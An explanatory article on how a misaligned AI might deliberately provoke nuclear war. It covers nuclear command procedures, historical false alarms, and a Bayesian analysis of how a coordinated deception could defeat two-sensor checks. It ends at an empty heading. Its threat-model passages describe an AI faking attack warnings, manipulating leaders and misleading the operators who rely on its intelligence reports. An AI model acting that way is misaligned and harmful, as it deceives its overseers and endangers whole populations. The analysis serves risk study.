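# Misaligned AI and nuclear war between states

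## What an AI-induced nuclear war means, and how nuclear command works

An AI-induced nuclear war is a nuclear exchange between states that an artificial intelligence (AI) system deliberately helps cause. The states fire their own weapons on the orders of their own leaders or officers, but the AI system affects what those people see, what they believe, or what their equipment does. No such war has happened. The idea combines two older worries, that a mistake or a trick could pull nuclear-armed states into a war none of them wanted, and that AI systems might come to pursue goals nobody gave them.

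AI researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, possibly while hiding this. This can happen because developers do not write goals directly into current systems. They train a large network on data and reward the outputs they like. The resulting behavior fits the training, but it is hard to know beforehand whether it will carry over to situations the training never covered. Here, a system has a goal if its behavior keeps steering toward some outcome and adapts when something blocks the way, whether or not the system has wishes or experiences. Misalignment comes in degrees, and most of it, such as a chatbot flattering people because flattery earned high ratings, would have nothing to do with war.

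### What the definition leaves out

The most important word in the definition is "deliberately", which distinguishes an AI-induced war from several other ways a nuclear war could start.

Accidental war begins with a technical fault or a mistake. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later campaigned for disarmament, mentions an exercise in which US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. The mistake did not lead to war.

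In inadvertent escalation, leaders intend each step they take but not the nuclear war that results. For example, a conventional air raid may hit something that the other side counts as part of its nuclear force. India came near this in May 2025, when it attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles. Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's armaments. In an unauthorized launch, somebody with control over a weapon fires it without a valid order. When a government or a terrorist group uses AI as a tool to start a war, that is human misuse, because the people supply the intention.

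An AI-induced nuclear war is most often confused with a war that AI progress makes more likely although no AI system aims at it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects ways this second kind of war might happen. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defense impenetrable, leaving a state unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could defeat such methods. But the fear alone might lead to war, since a state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to strike early in a crisis. The paper lists war between the powers and the loss of human control over AI as separate dangers, and an AI-induced nuclear war combines the two.

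Writers use these terms differently. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) uses "inadvertent escalation" for a war that a faulty warning system might have set off, which the scheme above would call accidental. So for any scenario, it helps to ask who or what was trying to cause the war. We can apply that question to three cases.

A bug in an AI warning program could lead to nuclear war. Messmer worries about neural networks (programs that learn patterns from data and whose reasoning is hard to trace) reporting an attack where there is none. A Soviet warning system made such a false report in 1983, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. If an officer believed an AI program's false report and a war followed, AI would have caused the war, but by accident, because the program had no goal of starting one.

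If a state uses AI to forge evidence that its enemy is about to attack someone else, the forgery serves the government's aim. The AI system is doing what its users want, so it is not misaligned in the narrow sense. The case would be different if the system, for its own ends, had persuaded its users to adopt the plan.

Wars caused by an AI system that misleads its own operators are hard to classify. Suppose an army uses the system to sift intelligence, and it reports things that its own analysis does not support. If it does so because a war, or a crisis leading to one, serves its goal, the case fits the definition of an AI-induced war. But the system may instead distort its reports for another reason, for example because confident reports scored well in training. A misaligned AI has then caused a war without aiming at it, which is an accident under the strict wording of the definition. In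 a third case, the system pursues some other goal, predicts war as a likely by-product and goes ahead anyway. It seems right to count this as AI-induced, much as the law does not excuse a man who burns down his house for the insurance with a lodger asleep upstairs. Investigators might never be able to tell these cases apart, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the distinction.

### Catalytic war

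The closest earlier concept to AI-induced nuclear war is catalytic war, a Cold War term for a war between two powers that a third party provokes on purpose. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. James Johnson, who wrote the book *AI and the Bomb*, revives the concept in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. He writes that the main fear at the time was that a small or new nuclear power would set off an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) acknowledges that no such war ever happened and that many considered the scheme unworkable. The third party had to make its own act look like a superpower's, and it risked the anger of both superpowers if they discovered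 the deception.

Johnson thinks digital technology has made the scheme more plausible, because a third party no longer needs its own weapon and can instead manipulate the information leaders act on. He expects this to be most dangerous when a crisis is already under way, forces are on high alert, leaders have little time, or governments have given subordinates launch authority in advance (pre-delegation). Leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst of the other side and may not have time to trace a deception to its source. His best real example is a minor incident in 2016, when a website published a made-up story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defense minister responded with a reminder that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons, and the matter ended after Israel's defense ministry said the story was false. Johnson's other examples are scenarios he invented,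 and he acknowledges that they could end well if someone spotted the forgery or one government privately reassured the other. He argues that the scheme is possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

In those scenarios the third party is always a state or a group of people using AI as a tool. If the AI system is itself the third party, the old reasoning needs some changes. Fear of exposure restrains a plotting state because it has cities to lose. An AI system has no territory to threaten, though a nuclear war would endanger the data centers and electricity it depends on, and the people who keep both running. The Cold War plotter was also outside the two powers, whereas an AI system might already be working inside one of them, as software that its armed forces chose and have come to trust.

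It is somewhat unclear how deeply AI is built into nuclear command systems. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), writes that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI tools into both their conventional and nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, agree that AI now contributes to many such systems, but think its main role for now is in support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring.

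Officials who discover a forgery in the middle of a crisis will ask which government made it, and they are unlikely to think at first that none did. Nor could they infer an AI system's involvement from motive, as they could with a small state that hoped to see its rivals ruined. But a state has spies, diplomats, money and armed forces, while an AI system has only the access that people have given it or that it has managed to gain, which may be very little.

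### The weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The estimates below, for January 2026, come from Kristensen and Korda. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile includes deployed warheads and those in central storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
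| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

These are outsiders' estimates, and they are more certain for the United States than for Israel or North Korea. The world total has fallen far from its 1986 peak of about 70,300 warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fall mostly to cuts in the 1990s. The number of usable warheads is now rising again.

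For a war that starts from a false alarm, the more relevant figure is the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea appear to keep all their warheads in storage and would need some preparation before they could fire. A deception that lasts fifteen minutes could therefore do the most harm between the United States and Russia. It would have to last longer to cause a launch by most of the other nuclear states.

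### From a warning to a launch

States order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons through a system called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the American version as the people, equipment and systems that let the president make informed nuclear decisions that can be carried out. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The military built them up piece by piece over decades. They monitor the situation, prepare plans, support the decision, transmit orders and keep the forces ready.

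The whole system has to satisfy what Americans call the "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority. These two requirements are in tension. Neither guards against a valid order that the president gives because of a false belief, so the locks and codes that enforce "never" would not stop it.

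Blair reconstructed minute by minute how the chain of command would handle a Russian missile attack. The warning would go first to Strategic Command and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot plume of the rising missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
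| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–18 | The president gives a decision to the Pentagon's war room, which checks the president's identity by code |
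| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order to the crews |
| 20–22 | Crews verify the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |

Blair wrote as a well-informed outsider, and his account assumes that everyone who is called answers the phone. Other sources broadly support it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) gives a flight time of about 30 minutes for missiles launched from Russian territory, and reports analysts' estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1975 RAND report in which Minuteman missiles reached high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

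Advisers may join the conference, but in Blair's account they only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president alone makes the decision, an arrangement known as sole authority. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes Michael Hayden, a retired general, describing the system as "not designed to debate the decision".

Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half the time, or about 15 minutes. On Blair's schedule, they would land before the launch order went out. The president could respond before the first explosions only if the steps were shortened.

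American and Russian practice relies on dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent methods of detection must confirm an attack before anyone authorizes retaliation. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars detect the objects in flight. The radar evidence arrives in minutes 10 to 15, when the president is already in conference and has heard the options, so for the first ten minutes the people in the chain of command are acting on satellite evidence alone.

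### Launch on warning and second strike

Launch on warning means firing in response to a detected attack before any warhead has landed. Launch under attack means nearly the same, and some analysts use it where the evidence of an attack is firmer. The option became technically possible in stages. According to the National Security Archive, radars that the United States completed in 1961 gave about fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack, and satellites improved on that from the early 1970s. The option entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

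The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in fixed silos that an enemy can target. The case for launching them before incoming warheads arrive is that an attacker who expects this has less to gain from striking first. The drawback is that the president must decide within minutes, based on sensor data, and cannot call the missiles back. Military planners have long had to weigh certainty against speed. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026), a summary of Strategic Command's rules on missile warning, describes a doctrine for regional theaters that accepts possible false warnings in exchange for earlier alerts.

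Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, relieves the pressure to launch quickly. It rests mainly on submarines, which are very hard for an enemy to find at sea. In Blair's timeline, US submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first Russian warheads have already exploded, so their part in the retaliation does not depend on launching before the warheads land. A president who trusts the submarines can wait to see whether the alarm is real. If AI progress ever made submarines easier to find, or merely made leaders think so, waiting would be harder to justify.

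China long kept its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate after surviving an attack. It may now be preparing to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. Kristensen and Korda report that the Pentagon believes China is adopting an "early warning counterstrike" posture, with satellites that can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. China still states that it will never use nuclear weapons first. If it adopted launch on warning, it would join the United States and Russia as a country where a false warning could lead to nuclear war within minutes.

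### Three routes and four premises

A misaligned AI could push states toward nuclear war by three routes. It could create a false warning, so that a government believes an attack is on its way. It could manipulate leaders over days or months, until they believe that the enemy is about to strike or that striking first is safer. Or it could act on the command system itself, either by interfering from outside or by using a role people have given it inside. False warnings matter most where forces stand ready to launch on warning, currently in the United States and Russia. Manipulation could work on any of the nine nuclear-armed governments, however ready their missiles are to launch.

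Whichever route one has in mind, the claim that this is a serious danger to humanity needs four things to be true.

1. Access. The AI system can reach the sensors, the leaders or the command systems, or the information that feeds them.
2. Failure of human checks. The officers, advisers and leaders along the chain do not catch the deception, or do not refuse to act on it.
3. Consequence. The war that follows is bad enough to threaten humanity's future, whether by extinction, by the collapse of civilization or by leaving the survivors unable to keep control of AI. RAND, an American research institute, examined the extinction question in 2025.
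4. Motive. A nuclear war, or a serious risk of one, would serve the system's goals.

If each premise had a 50 percent chance of being true and the premises were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be about 6 percent. That figure is unreliable because the premises are not independent. A system capable enough to gain access is probably also better at getting past human checks, which raises the combined probability. The link between consequence and motive lowers it, because the more thoroughly a war wrecks power grids, chip factories and data centers, the less an AI system that runs on them would have to gain from it.

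## Past false alarms and why none led to a launch

Warning systems have repeatedly shown nuclear attacks that were not happening. In every known case, somebody recognized the error before anyone fired a nuclear weapon. These episodes are the best evidence on whether human checks would hold, because they show what real officers did with a few minutes to decide. American officials wrote memos about the alarms of 1978 to 1980 within days, and archives have since released many of them, but what we know of the Soviet and Russian alarms comes mainly from the memories of the people involved. All of these alarms came from faults or misreadings, whereas somebody planning a deception would try to get past the checks.

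### How often the alarm sounds

In 1979, American officers handled warnings of possible attacks through telephone conferences among four command posts: NORAD in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's war room; and a backup war room in Maryland. If the evidence held up, the duty officers called in more senior people. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences at each level.

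| Conference | Who joins | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 | 0 |

There were about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Some followed adjustments to the sensors, and others followed heat sources in the air or on the ground that resembled a rocket motor. Possible threats came up about once every five days in 1979 and nearly twice as often in 1980. Soviet missile tests added to the workload. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown 1980), which suggested answers to press questions, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that there were about 50 to 60 of these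 tests a year, and that duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the tracks pointed in harmless directions. NORAD also estimated that its machines produced false data by themselves two or three times a year, but it kept no records of such faults before June 1980.

Serious alarms also occurred in years other than 1979 and 1980. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received the threat assessment calls at the White House. In his *Daily Report Item* of 21 June, Odom (1978) reported the third such call of that year, which lasted seven minutes. Odom thought an attack very unlikely from the beginning because the false reading came from a radar that was among the last sensors to see an incoming missile.

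### Two kinds of sensor and two paths to the screen

Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, works because satellites and radars fail for different reasons. Sunlight can look like the heat of a rocket motor to a satellite, but radar will not show an object climbing toward North America. Falling space debris can look like a warhead on radar, but satellites will not have detected a launch.

Satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts, and NORAD also sent each post its own processed version. A duty officer in Nebraska could therefore compare the sensor data with NORAD's version. This protected against a computer garbling a correct reading, which a second sensor alone would not do.

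Both protections take time, and a submarine firing from near the coast may leave very little of it for comparing anything.

### Thule, October 1960

The first famous alarm came before either protection was complete. On 5 October 1960 the new radar station at Thule, in Greenland, sent NORAD signals that computers interpreted as a mass missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright 2015) gives the computed certainty as 99.9 percent. The signals were radar echoes from the moon, which was rising over Norway. The radar was powerful enough to receive them, but nobody had programmed the computers to expect them.

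The 99.9 percent is less impressive because NORAD's officers were looking at data from a station that engineers were still testing. According to the Air Force's own history, Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Thule had reached its initial operating status only on 1 October, four days before the alarm. It had four scanning radars but lacked the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms, which crews began building that month. The Air Force did not declare the station operable, even by manual methods, until 31 December.

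Accounts differ on how they dismissed the alarm. Time magazine described a television re-creation in which the computers gave no launch or impact point for the objects, so the commander concluded that they were not missiles. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* says the deciding clue was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the United Nations. Both clues may have played a part. Thule was meant to give at least fifteen minutes' warning, so they had some time to think, and the alarm seems not to have gone beyond NORAD.

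### The "training tape" of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the warning screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The best record is the explanation Brown wrote for Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* twelve days after the event.

Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning display. The data looked real enough that NORAD's staff did not at first recognize them as a test and began the alert procedures. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the display did not match the sensors. It showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally, and the radars were tracking no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference ruled the warning false less than six minutes after it began, by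 Brown's count. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time at eight minutes.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces this alarm to software that engineers were running to simulate an attack and test NORAD's computers. The simulation somehow crossed into the regular display. Many popular accounts wrongly say that a technician loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

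Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert, contradicting the common claim that they went on high alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that missile crews went to the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Brown had a reason to make the system look good, but he was writing a secret memo to a president who could check it, so his version deserves more weight.

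The best-known story about the alarm comes from Robert Gates, later the CIA director, who heard it from Brzezinski. In his account, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls back to say 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski means to phone Carter, Odom calls a third time to say that the other sensors show nothing. Much of this is hard to reconcile with the alarm of 9 November 1979. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) reproduces a press report that officials did not think the alert urgent enough to notify top leaders. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, relied on such reports when he complained to Carter that neither Carter nor his defense secretary had been informed. A note to Odom in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* quotes the complaint. The alarm of 3 June 1980 did begin in the small hours, and Odom listened to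 that night's conference call, which he found "eerie". Gates or Brzezinski may have confused the two events.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes a false alarm that began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's screens stayed clear for twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's screens never showed an attack. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off as a precaution. The conference ended 32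 minutes after the first false number appeared.

Brown told Carter that the people in the command centers had recognized the error within two or three minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, they could tell because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no order that a real attack would produce, and the attack shown differed from one command post to another.

The cause was a 46-cent chip in the communications equipment. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending out.

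The same fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the backup war room's showed 9,000. It came back on 6 June, despite a software change meant to catch it, and bomber crews started their engines again. The chip is a probable but unproven cause. Brown later reported that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests.

NORAD then installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for line checks. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

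### Petrov, September 1983

On the night of 25–26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new infrared satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. No Soviet document comparable to Brown's memos is public, so this outline depends on later accounts by Petrov and by Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who made the incident known in the 1990s.

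He later explained that he had been taught to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, so five made no sense, and that he did not fully trust the new satellites. The ground radars showed nothing, but this did not rule out an attack, because American missiles would have taken roughly a quarter of an hour to come into their view. He admitted in interviews that he had not been sure. Investigators later blamed the alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that lined up with the satellite's view.

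Petrov, often described as the man who declined to launch Soviet missiles, had no power to launch them. His job was to judge the warning data and report it, and the General Staff and the political leadership were above him. If he had confirmed the warning, they might or might not have waited for radar data. The alarm came at a tense time, three weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board and six weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer 83.

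### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews saw a large rocket rise off the coast of Norway. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled the start of an American attack, perhaps a single submarine missile meant to blind the radars before a larger strike. Such an attack might have left Moscow about ten minutes to respond. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was not coming toward them.

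Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that President Boris Yeltsin reported activating Russia's mobile nuclear command system because of the launch. The usual account goes further and has him opening his nuclear briefcase and coming close to a decision. Yeltsin made his claim in public the next day, during an unpopular war in Chechnya, when he had reason to look like a leader in command. If he was telling the truth, this is the only one of the five alarms that reached a head of state while it was still going on. Even then, activating the system would have put him in contact with his commanders but would not have ordered a launch.

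### What exposed the errors

| Alarm | Independent sensor | What looked wrong | Relations at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | None in service | No launch or impact points | Poor, but Khrushchev was in New York |
| November 1979 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Display did not match the sensors | Poor |
| June 1980 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Random, changing numbers | Bad, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
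| September 1983 | Radars showed nothing, but it was too early | Only five missiles | Very bad |
| January 1995 | No public record of a satellite check | One rocket, not heading for Russia | Good |

In the two NORAD cases, the fault lay in equipment downstream of the sensors, and independent sensors showed that the alarms were false. In 1960 and 1983 the sensor itself was wrong, and the other kind of sensor either did not exist yet or could not yet have detected anything. The two-sensor rule therefore helped least when the alarm came from a sensor's false reading.

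The only clue common to all five false alarms was that the attack they showed looked implausible. That clue depends on officers having a fixed idea of what an attack looks like, and a less absurd error can get further. On 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that under the rules the Pentagon's duty officer should have brought Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into the call, and that the war room considered it. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use his remaining four or five minutes.

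Low political tension explains less than popular accounts suggest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the skepticism in November 1979 to low tension, but Soviet-American relations were already difficult that autumn and were worse in 1980 and 1983. None of the five alarms, however, occurred during a military confrontation.

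A less well-known false alarm occurred on 28 October 1962, in the last hours of the Cuban missile crisis, when radar operators in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan traces the report to a test tape that was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Nobody caught the error before the predicted time of impact, which passed without an explosion.

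Individual judgment mattered most in 1983, when one Soviet officer had to interpret ambiguous data for everyone above him. In the American cases, staff at several command posts assessed the warnings at once, so the outcome depended less on one person's temperament. All of them needed time, and they had it partly because no plan obliged the president to act on the first signal. After the June alarms, Odom wanted more time. His *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* urged measures that would let the United States ride out a large attack and respond when the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

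### Safeguards or luck

Officials at the time concluded that the safeguards worked. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly recognized the machines' error. Later skeptics of the "near miss" literature rely on the same report. A columnist at the defense site Warrior Maven points out that no missile attack conference had ever taken place and calls the claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated. They seem right that the United States was not close to nuclear war. Bomber crews had started their engines, but several people would have had to make further mistakes before anyone ordered a launch.

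Sagan thinks the officials drew the wrong lesson. He treats these alarms as "normal accidents", which complex systems produce sooner or later because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. Blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician lets an organization keep believing that its design is sound. He also asks what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, when officers would have been more nervous. Reporters in 1980 raised a related worry, that Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off and increase their own alert level in response. A Pentagon official replied only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

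Brown told Carter privately that the failures had weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". A week later, he wrote in a talking point for the press that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data. He still trusted the people, but he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead them to ignore a real one. Skepticism carries that risk, because an officer who has dismissed dozens of false alarms finds it easier to dismiss the next warning, even if it is real.

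The thousands of routine conferences are good evidence that duty officers can filter noise, but there is much less evidence from serious alarms. Odom's three calls in 1978 and the senators' four in 1979 and 1980 make at least seven threat assessment conferences, none of which led to a missile attack conference. If each had had a one-in-three chance of doing so, all seven would have stopped short of one only about 6 percent of the time, so the true chance was probably lower. At one in ten, the same result would have happened almost half the time. Seven cases are too few to distinguish a one-in-ten chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance. Even a missile attack conference only brings in the president and is not itself a decision to launch.

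Survivorship bias weakens the record further. If an alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be few historians left to count it, or at least far fewer people asking the question. The bias affects the final outcome much more than the steps before it, so it is more useful to ask how many checks remained in each alarm than to note that nobody launched. By that measure, June 1980 was fairly safe, 1983 was worse, and no technical checks remained for the Tampa report. Writers also retell the most dramatic alarms, which makes the past look more dangerous, while government secrecy makes it look safer. The public learned of the 28 May 1980 fault only decades later, and there may be Soviet cases that nobody outside Russia knows about.

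Some alarms come from a real missile launched by accident rather than from a sensor error. On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it. Two days later India acknowledged that it had fired the missile by accident during maintenance, and it eventually dismissed three officers. Pakistan held back even before it had that explanation. There was only one missile, it did little damage, and the two countries were not fighting at the time. If the same missile had crossed the border in May 2025, when India was attacking Pakistani air bases, Pakistani officers would have had little reason to think it was an accident.

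## How a deliberate deception differs from a technical fault

The known false alarms of nuclear attack came from the moon, sunlight, a bad chip, test software and a research rocket, and nobody meant any of them to start a war. No public record shows anyone deliberately faking a nuclear attack warning. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a study for the American security group NTI, reported that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system, and used the faulty chip of 1980 to illustrate what one might do. Anyone judging whether a deception could work therefore has to reason from faults, which differ from deceptions in ways that make the record less reassuring than it looks.

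### Random faults and chosen moments

Risk models usually treat false alarms as random. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the danger between the United States and Russia using fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that have to combine, and Poisson processes, in which events arrive independently at a steady average rate. This approach suits accidental causes, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds, and it implies that a serious alarm will seldom coincide with a crisis. American forces spent 30 days on heightened alert around the Cuban missile crisis. If serious alarms come twice a year, as they did in 1979, the chance of at least one in a given 30 days is about 15 percent. The Tampa report of October 1962 did fall within those 30 days by coincidence, but someone planning a deception could wait for a crisis,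 or for its tensest hour.

Faults also tend to affect one part of the system. The faulty chip of June 1980 did not affect the sensors, so officers could find the error by comparing sensor data with what the screens showed. A deceiver who understood that check would try to make the sources agree. Officers also doubted the alarms because they looked implausible, and a deceiver would try to make a false alarm look plausible.

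A deceiver faces some difficulties that do not apply to faults. Sensors produce odd readings hundreds of times a year, so unlikely combinations eventually occur. A deceiver may get one or two attempts, against secret procedures that are hard to rehearse for, and a failed attempt would put everyone on guard. Duty officers have also compared sources and doubted their screens in the past, and a deception would have to withstand the same checks. Officers have stopped every known fault, but that is weak evidence of how often they would stop something designed to get past them.

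### How much a warning should change a leader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why the difference matters. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that at any given moment the chance that an attack is under way is one in a million in calm times and one in a thousand in a crisis. Suppose also that each type of sensor always detects a real attack and gives a false signal one time in a thousand. If *p* is the chance of attack before the signal and *f* the chance of a false signal, the chance of attack after the signal is

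p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

For example, a million calm moments might contain one real attack, which the sensor detects, and about 1,000 false signals. A signal would then mean an attack about one time in 1,001, or 0.1 percent. If a second sensor of another type fails independently at the same rate, both give a false signal at once only about one time in a million. There is then one real double signal for each false one, so the chance of attack is 50 percent. If a million moments in a crisis contain 1,000 real attacks, one sensor's signal means a 50 percent chance of attack, and signals from both mean a 99.9 percent chance.

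This assumes that the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. A common cause is a single fault or deception that makes several seemingly independent checks fail together. Suppose that, at any calm moment, a common cause has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making both sensors show an attack that is not happening. Over a million calm moments, it would produce about 1,000 false double signals, compared with about one from coincidence.

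| Chance that an attack is real | One sensor, no common cause | Two independent sensors | Two sensors, possible common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Crisis | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |

The second signal now only doubles the odds of an attack, whereas an independent one would have multiplied them by a thousand. Even that gain arises because the common cause also makes a single signal less trustworthy. The chance of attack after one signal is 0.05 percent in calm times and 33 percent in a crisis. More sensors would not help either if the same cause could reach them all, because the chance of attack cannot rise above p / (p + c), where *p* is the chance of an attack before any signal and *c* is the chance of the common cause. Even a one-in-a-million common cause would lower the chance of attack after two signals in calm times from 50 percent to about 33.

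A leader who wrongly assumed independence in the crisis case would believe the attack was almost certain when the evidence justified no more than even odds. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) recommends Bayesian software for early-warning analysts, but cautions that its results are only as credible as the analyst's own model of the threat. If that model leaves out deception, the software will put the probability of attack at 99.9 percent. The inputs are also a problem. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* points out that such probabilities may rest on so little evidence that the figures are fuzzy. There are no recorded cases of a deliberate common cause.

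### Why a crisis helps the deceiver

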